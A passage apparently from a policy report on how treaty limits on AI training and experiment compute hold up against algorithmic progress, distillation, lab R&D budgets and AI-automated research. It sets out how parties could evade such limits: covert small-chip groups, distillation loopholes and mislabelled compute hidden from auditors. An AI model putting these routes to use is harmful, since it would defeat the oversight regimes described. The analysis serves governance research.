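The other scale-dependent change is in how developers split a compute budget between model size (parameters) and training text (tokens). In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured large models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with its Chinchilla model, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion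 tokens under the new one. The new split reaches the same performance with 3.7 times less compute, and the gain is greater in larger runs.

Extrapolated to 2023, when the trend in notable models stood at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the pieces multiply to

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two make up 88% of the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the remaining 2.6-fold gain amounts to only about 9% a year between 2012 and 2023. Much of the steady progress in the older estimates may therefore have come from developers using two good ideas in ever larger training runs.

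A rate of algorithmic progress such as "three times a year" means little in a treaty unless the treaty also names the older method used for comparison. In a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the one before, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. Developers under a future limit already use Transformers and know the Chinchilla rule, so further gains at a fixed size of training run have to come from new ideas or better data.

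### How far to trust the scale-dependence result

The reconstruction is less certain than a figure like 88% suggests. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Epoch AI points out in its review that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the sizes in the extrapolation. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better than they appear to, since nobody has spent years tuning large ones. The two big changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, but the experiments did not test better data or anything developed after 2023, including reasoning training. The central total of 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than the figure it was meant to explain.

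*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slow progress at small scale in a separate experiment and traced most of it to better data. Patel and Han combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training texts from each of those years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer recipes improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 and newer data by a factor of 12. Together, they improved it by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Patel and Han warn that small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text, and that runs of this size miss methods that help only at larger scale. The source of a gain matters little for a compute limit, which restricts neither better algorithms nor better text.

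*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies Gundlach's argument to MIRI's proposed cap. If most past gains depended on larger runs, a hard cap on run size would stay effective for longer than its drafters expected, and the case for also banning research would be weaker. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, in which methods improved 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

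*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the best case against relying on this. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow every year. Under a long-lasting limit, they would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The record can't settle the question, because the leading laboratories have never had to work under a fixed limit.

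### What happens to a fixed limit

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the limit can do what once took g^t times as much computation. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run three years later can match one that would have needed 27 times the cap at the start if g is 3, 216 times if g is 6, and 4,096 times if g is 16. When g is 6, the equivalent starting computation is about twice the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

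The same arithmetic applies to groups too small for inspectors to find. At 40% of peak performance, eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, complete about 10²³ FLOP in a year. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 200 times as much. The eight chips could train a comparable model in a year after ln 200 ÷ ln g years of algorithmic progress.

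| Gain per year | Basis | A 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years does what once took | Years until eight H100s can match a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small runs | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 11.7 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median for catch-up | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 |

The last three rows may overstate how quickly a group with eight chips could match GPT-4. Their rates come from years in which the largest runs kept growing, so they may include gains that only larger runs could bring, which this group would not get. The first row's rate comes from an experiment that held compute fixed. At that rate, the group would need more than a decade to match GPT-4.

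Scher's data, however, suggest that the faster rates were more accurate for GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index he used. Between March 2023 and July 2025, the training compute needed to score at least 20 fell by a fitted 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in all. On that measure, developers closed most of the 200-fold gap in 28 months.

A model that matches GPT-4's score may still know much less than GPT-4. The index gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which nobody trained for in early 2023. Its scores for some older models are estimates of unknown origin, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. Some small models probably also learned from larger ones, but a small covert group could do the same, so this doesn't make the result less relevant to an agreement. Drafters should plan on rates nearer the faster ones for capabilities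 that large models already have, though the slower rates are more plausible for capabilities that no model has reached.

### Gains that a training limit misses

After pretraining, developers train a model further on selected examples and on tasks with rewards, and they connect it to tools. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, each of these techniques usually improves results by the same amount as 5 to 30 times more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to roughly 10 times more compute on difficult science and mathematics tests. Companies publish too little about this stage for anyone to calculate a yearly rate of improvement. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year but hasn't explained it.

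A treaty can count these later stages toward a training run's total, but its text has to specify this. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to train other models that wrote the training examples. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capability with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. If a treaty also excludes it, developers can use distillation to get around the limit. But counting all of it would mean that a student who trains a small model on a large commercial model's answers has broken a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the large model took more than that to train.

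A limit on training compute does not cover the compute a model uses to reason before answering. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP. This may make the answer much better without any more training compute.

Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because a single task usually costs little. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic on LessWrong replied that the cost of running the model does matter for economically useful work. Whether the cost matters depends on what the parties want to prevent. Limiting the total number of chips would do little to stop someone planning one attack, who could still pay for a great deal of reasoning. It would do more to hinder automating the work of a whole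 company, which takes reasoning on millions of tasks.

### Ways of revising the limit

The simplest remedy is a schedule that lowers the limit every year, so that the parties negotiate only once and know future limits in advance. To hold capability constant, however, the limit has to fall as fast as methods improve. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would reach 10²³, a year's work for eight H100s, after 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, 1.3 years if sixfold, and ten months if sixteenfold. From then on, the treaty would forbid runs that inspectors have almost no chance of detecting. If the schedule assumes threefold improvement and the true rate is sixfold, the error also doubles each year, and after five years the limit is 32 times too high.

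Alternatively, the parties could let a technical body adjust the limit as evidence comes in. There are precedents for delegating such a decision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it allows the European Commission to change that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, if the parties cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical, and the change binds all parties.

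The body could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year, training models with the latest public methods and comparing them with a reference method named in the treaty. That would settle which baseline to use. Small tests would miss scale-dependent innovations, and large ones would require the body to train models at or above the limit it enforces. The tests would also miss laboratories' secret methods unless the laboratories disclosed them. Benchmark data could warn of faster progress. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

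The members of such a body would represent governments with opposite interests, and each could find a credible estimate to support its position. The treaty's default, which applies when members cannot agree, therefore matters more than the voting rule. A deadlock would help those who want to build stronger models if the limit stays fixed until members agree to lower it, and those who want restraint if the limit falls on a schedule until members agree to halt the reductions.

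With capability triggers, the parties don't have to agree on an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. The triggers also capture gains from post-training and, if testers give the model enough time, from longer reasoning. But testing requires a finished model and access to it, so capability triggers would work better alongside a compute limit than in place of one. If a declared model trained below the limit passes the capability threshold, the parties learn that the limit is too high.

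A cap on the number of chips, rather than on the size of training runs, also weakens as algorithms improve, because better methods get more out of every chip. The cap has to be set in operations per second, or parties could replace old chips with faster ones. Its advantage is that parties have to divide their chips between final training and every other use. About 290 H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 100 days, but if a country has only those chips, generating training data, running experiments and letting models reason for longer all take time from that run.

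A chip cap also stops the growth in compute that scale-dependent methods need. Some plans would do the reverse, such as a proposal called AI 2040, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that good methods become hard to overlook with that much compute. If nobody had invented the Transformer, it says, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM so clearly in today's large runs that somebody would soon notice. On this evidence, parties that want slower algorithmic progress should stop the growth in compute first.

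## Limiting the compute used for experiments

Even if the stock of chips stopped growing, laboratories could use a larger share of it for research. An agreement could therefore also limit the compute used for experiments. Inspectors cannot see researchers' ideas, but researchers need chips to test them. If finding better methods takes a lot of testing, a cap on experiments would slow that research.

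### Capping operations or capping chips

A FLOP cap limits how many operations a researcher or company may use in a given period. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives 10²¹ FLOP a month as an example. A regulator could renew the allowance every month, or only after an audit confirms that nobody has used it for a forbidden purpose. Enforcing the cap would require either a central cloud service that cuts off customers at the limit or chips that count their own operations.

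A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips that a party may own and use. In Barnett's example, a cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) allows five Nvidia H100s or 16 of the older A100s. Governments would need a registry of AI chips and a way to check where each chip is.

A cap on total compute and a cap on hardware stop different experiments. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use up an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP in a month. A team could also use it up in five minutes on 8,000 rented H100s, which is long enough to test a method for coordinating thousands of chips. A hardware cap of five chips would rule out that test, but the team could run those five chips for years.

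Both caps are simplest to enforce if they cover everything a party does with its chips. A company can't serve millions of users with five H100s, so it would need an exemption for that work, and someone would have to determine which operations on its chips were experiments. The agreement also has to define a party. If every university group has its own allowance, a thousand groups can divide up a research programme, and a company could try to do the same with subsidiaries.

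### What 36 innovations took

Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied how much past research such caps would have stopped. He chose two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then traced the pretraining methods in these models and their predecessors to the papers that introduced them, which gave him 36 innovations. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper, including comparison models, and recorded the total speed of the hardware. Some figures came directly from the researchers who wrote the papers.

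| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the published experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the Transformer's central calculation by moving less data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
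| PTD-P (2021) | Divides the training of a very large model among thousands of chips | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against the amount of training text | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not reported |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not reported |

At 40% of its peak speed, a single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine do the same mathematics more efficiently. These methods don't change the result, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to test them. They only need to run a few steps and measure how fast the hardware works, though this may take a lot of hardware.

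Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted under various compute caps. A cap of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used to train OpenAI's leading model of 2019, GPT-2, would have allowed about half of them. So would the eight-H100 cap that Scher cites. Barnett concludes that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on a training run would not have prevented any of the 36, since even multi-token prediction used less than that across all its experiments.

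The result for hardware is weaker than the one for operations. Only 23 of the 36 entries include a hardware figure, and the 13 without one include nine of the 11 innovations that took the most operations. A limit of eight H100s would therefore probably have ruled out the experiments, as published, for more than half of the full list. But researchers could have used fewer chips for longer. Eight H100s running for a year would have been enough for the published experiments behind any one of 29 innovations.

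Excluding innovations with negligible operations, the FLOP needed for an innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity rose by a factor of 2.14. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the increase. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress.

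That forecast assumes that researchers need all the compute they use. Barnett also found that papers from teams with more hardware reported more operations, as one would expect if researchers run larger experiments simply because they have the chips. A cap would push them back towards experiments that use less compute, and nobody knows how much compute they could cut without missing good ideas.

### What the papers leave out

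Researchers seldom publish their failures, and Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, so his totals are lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. The innovations could have required less, because a team with fewer chips would have tested smaller models and abandoned unpromising ideas sooner. It might also have looked for different innovations that take little compute to develop and help small models most.

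Barnett could not list methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept secret, and these may have required much larger experiments. He also left out post-training, where experiments have probably used less compute, though this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The list probably overstates the Chinese share of innovations, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, had developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

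The count also gives every innovation the same weight, although Gundlach and colleagues found that two methods, the Transformer and Chinchilla, account for most of the historical gain. A GPT-2-sized cap would have allowed the Transformer's experiments but ruled out Chinchilla's.

The largest gap may be validation, the later work that shows whether a method still helps in bigger models. A few entries in Barnett's list suggest how much compute this can add. The experiments behind rotary position embedding, a type of positional encoding, took about 10²⁰ FLOP in 2021. Two years later, Meta researchers used about 10²² FLOP, a hundred times as much, to adjust it for longer texts. OpenAI's researchers used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill in missing text, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to confirm its value.

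In 2025, practitioners including Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior researchers at Google, reported that ideas that look promising in small tests often fail at larger scale. Small tests also understate the value of innovations whose benefits grow with scale, so under a strict compute cap researchers would keep some bad ideas and discard some good ones.

How informative a small experiment is depends on how large the agreement allows training runs to be. An experiment of 10²² FLOP is 0.01% of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its result may not hold at that size. If the agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same experiment is 1% of the largest run allowed and a much better guide to it. An agreement with a low limit on training runs would therefore need a stricter cap on experiments for the cap to have the same effect.

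### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories' spending suggests that their experiments use more compute than the published ones, which use little. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute budget from figures that the company had shown to investors and that newspapers had reported. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, $3 billion on training and, after Epoch AI's adjustment for accounting over several years, about $2 billion on research. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D). It then estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

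Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how many operations went into the companies' released models and converted these to dollars at typical rental prices.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
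|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the R&D total still includes the work on them.

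The rest of the R&D spending paid for experiments, for generating training data, and for training models that the companies never released, and no outsider has a separate figure for each use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will devote 35% of its compute to experiments. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured dollars, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people debug code or wait for the next test, so research accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

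Even so, these budgets are far larger than those of the experiments in the published papers. The experiments for all 36 of Barnett's innovations total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a million hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed, or $2 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI spent about 2,500 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 alone. The comparison is crude, but it shows that the published successes are a poor guide to the cost of looking for them. A cap on experiments would slow laboratories a great deal if they need most of that money to weed out failures and check ideas at scale, but they could economise if they run large experiments mainly because they have the chips.

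Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which is some evidence that developers need the experiments. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should be able to skip many of the failures. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, as does Anthropic's accusation of distillation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Copying has evidently not removed the need for these companies to find out what works on their own systems, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

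### Research under chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese laboratories may not be a good test of research under a compute cap. Barnett infers from his data that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they probably already have enough hardware for the kind of experiments he catalogued.

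DeepSeek's papers support the claim that its hardware was sufficient, but they describe research that used far more compute than Barnett's strictest caps allow. All five DeepSeek innovations in his list took more compute than GPT-2's training run, and three took more than 10²³ FLOP. Together, the five took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or a sixth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month, the experiments behind one of them, multi-head latent attention, would have taken 13 years.

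MiniMax and Z.ai also had enough chips by that standard. Both companies rely mainly on rented computing services. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax's R&D budget would pay for 5,000 to 11,000 chips for a full year, and Z.ai's for 8,000 to 16,000. The export controls left both companies with much less compute than OpenAI, but with roughly a thousand times as much as a group with eight H100s.

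The Chinese work does show how researchers adapt to limited hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market that has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes an answer, and DeepSeek stored many numbers in eight bits instead of 16 during training, which saves memory and time. These techniques are sensible to develop when hardware is scarce, but they are also useful to anyone with plenty of it, so an agreement that restricts chips may encourage research that later makes every chip more productive.

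It is harder to tell how much the controls slowed DeepSeek, because nobody can observe what it would have found with ten times as many chips. The findings in its papers show that moderate scarcity does not stop algorithmic research. But they give little basis for predicting the effect of a cap a thousand times stricter, or for judging whether the controls delayed China's progress by months.

### Moving compute out of capability research

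Several proposals from 2026 would change how a laboratory may use its compute without changing the total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests minimum shares for particular uses. In its example, reported by Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, at least 70% would go to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research (work that makes models stronger). Another of the group's options is a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers. Under the plan by Fist and colleagues, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

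A minimum share for safety slows algorithmic progress only if the compute comes out of capability research. A company could also take it from customers and carry on with its research as before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these sources in a model of one laboratory. Progress depends on research compute according to

speed of progress = φ × (research share × total compute)^ε,

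where φ is the productivity of the AI systems that help with the research and ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that ε is 0.5. Halving the research share then reduces the speed of progress by 29%, not by half.

The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project expects this period to last 18 months at full speed. Half of the laboratory's compute goes to capability research, and its total compute doubles every six months. If the laboratory halves the research share, it finishes only 4.1 months later, because its growing stock of chips makes up for much of the cut. With a fixed stock, the delay would be 7.5 months. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's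 minimum shares. Cutting research from 50% to 5% of compute would lengthen the period from 18 months to about 33 if compute kept growing, and to 57 if it did not.

These figures illustrate how limits on research compute and on chips reinforce each other, but they are not forecasts. The value of ε is an assumption, and the true value depends on how well researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing compute with more thought. Halving research compute would slow progress by 19% if ε were 0.3 and by 50% if it were 1. Gan's category of capability research also includes final training runs, so a cap on experiments alone would affect only part of it.

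In Gan's model, whether companies should take safety compute from customers or from research depends on how much research they already do. When research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, slowing it harms customers less than giving them less compute now. Anthropic may be above that level. According to the filing for its stock market listing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. But the rest includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

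Companies have promised shares of compute before. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team leading that research less than a year later. Nobody outside the company could have audited the pledge, because OpenAI did not publish how it used its chips.

### What an outsider would have to see

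Accountants could confirm part of such a split from ordinary business records. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The filing lists the cost of serving paying customers separately because investors need it to judge profits, and an auditor can check this figure against customers' bills and usage logs. The filing does not show how the company divides the rest among training, research and internal use.

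Anthropic itself may not know precisely how its compute is divided. Gan quotes the company as saying it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but it based this on a best-effort labelling of one week's work. Enforcing a share would require labelling every job on every chip and giving outsiders a way to check that the labels are true. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

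Even complete records of every job would not be enough to identify which experiments are safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began largely as research into making AI follow human wishes. It then helped to turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT. An inspector could not have classified an early experiment as safety or capabilities research by reading its code, or even by knowing the laboratory's intentions. In Gan's simulations, this kind of overlap weakened fixed rules more than uncertainty about how well safety research works did.

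The AI Futures Project would count only published safety research toward the minimum, so that outsiders could judge whether the work was real. But publishing the research would also give competitors any methods in it that make models stronger. A pause on all research would remove the need to distinguish safety research from other research, but inspectors would still have to confirm that no inference compute was being used to generate training data or run experiments.

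Small errors in the accounts would matter because individual experiments need so little compute. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s that mislabelled 1% of its compute would have a thousand chips for hidden research. In about six weeks, those chips could repeat the published experiments behind all 36 of Barnett's innovations.

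## Allowing for AI systems that do the research

Limits on training runs and experiments barely restrict running finished models. This mattered little for research when people came up with all the ideas and wrote all the code. Now models write much of the code, so a laboratory can use some of its chips to run models that add to the work of its research staff. If these models find a way to halve the computation needed to run them, the laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips and use the additional ones to look for further improvements.

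A freeze on chips does not stop this loop. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast ideas run out and how much researchers can achieve without more experiments.

### Growth on a fixed stock of chips

Economists describe the loop with an equation adapted from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. In its simplest form,

rate of progress = A^(−b) × (A × K)^l.

Here A is the quality of the software, measured as the research work that AI systems can do with one unit of compute, and K is the compute that runs them, so A × K is the size of the AI research staff. The rate of progress is A's annual percentage growth, apart from a constant that sets the units.

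The exponent b measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If b is 1, doubling A halves the rate of progress for a staff of the same size. The exponent l measures the benefit of a larger staff. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that l is somewhat less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

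With K fixed, the two powers of A combine:

rate of progress = K^l × A^(l − b).

Each doubling of A then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(l − b). If l is greater than b, every doubling takes less time than the one before. If l is smaller than b, every doubling takes longer. Suppose that l is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Value of b | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
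|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months. Software cannot improve without limit, so the equation must fail before then. It helps in judging whether progress is speeding up, but it is a poor guide to where progress ends.

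A cap on chips would lower K. If l is 1, halving the number of chips would double all the times in the table, so the 32-fold improvement in the first row would take 67 months. But each doubling would still take less time than the one before, because K does not affect the difference between l and b.

Researchers estimate the ratio l ÷ b by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, collects such estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central figures are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 in two estimates for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above 1, while those for chess and vision include values on both sides of it. Compute also grew in all these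 fields, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

The simple equation leaves out experiments. If researchers have to test every idea on chips, and a laboratory gets a hundred times more researchers but no more compute for experiments, most of their ideas will be waiting to be tested.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarce holds back the whole. A standard formula for combining experiment compute C and the number of researchers N, when both matter equally at the start, is

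research effort = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × N^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of C × N. Starting from C = 1 and N = 1, where research effort is also 1, the formula gives very different results for a laboratory that gains a hundredfold staff of AI researchers:

| σ | 100 times the researchers, same experiment compute | 100 times the researchers, a tenth of the experiment compute |
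|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 27 |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would eventually slow. The last column shows the effect of a 90% cut in experiment compute, which is relevant to the caps described in the previous section. The cut removes 90% of the enlarged staff's research effort with σ at 0.5, but only about 12% with σ at 2, because the AI researchers work around the shortage.

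Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from spending at four laboratories: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They reasoned that a company's spending shows how easily it can swap one input for another. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so if compute and labour are good substitutes, laboratories should have bought a lot more compute for each employee.

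Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In their first model, research compute per employee was 2.6% higher for every 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices. That gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers could readily replace compute.

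Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. What counts is then

number of useful experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute,

where x measures how much a small experiment reveals about a large run. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so fast that an experiment of this kind became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. In this model σ comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

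The same data thus support opposite answers. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the ratio never changes, the second model in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed either. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make its result badly wrong. The first model has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate so much.

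### Davidson's reply

In the 2025 post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought answers the bottleneck argument. He argues that better researchers can learn more from the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale, and stopping them early when the results look poor. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this would increase x. AI researchers who learned to rely on runs a tenth of the current size could do ten times as many useful experiments without new hardware.

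This is plausible for methods that take almost no computation to test, as several in Barnett's study did. It is less plausible for ideas that work in small runs but fail in large ones. To predict those failures, AI systems doing the research would need a better theory of what changes with scale, and they might need large experiments to develop it.

A low limit on training runs would itself ease the compute bottleneck on research, because small experiments predict the results of small runs better than those of large ones. Unless the agreement also cut the compute available for experiments, AI systems doing research could find new methods more easily than they can today.

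### Estimates of the feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between the two models of experiments. They ask how much the latest improvement in AI has raised research productivity, with whatever bottlenecks exist. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1.

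The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow roughly threefold a year, so this term is 1. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by 6.5 points, so the third term is 6.5. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each additional point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

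Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI helped programmers. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from the staff's own impressions, but the latest points may well have raised productivity by more than the average.

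The conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, from data that end in 2023. With Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold a year, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. An agreement should therefore not rely on the loop being safely below the threshold.

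An acceleration could also stop by itself. AI systems may improve some parts of training quickly while others still need people, and the slower parts would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a maximum gain. If a program uses half of a chip's peak speed, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect the fastest progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding. A spurt in coding could be serious for the parties to an agreement even if AI remained mediocre at most other work, because coding skill is useful in cyberattacks.

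Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that the simple equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so it gains no additional workers. For an acceleration to last, both must improve fast enough.

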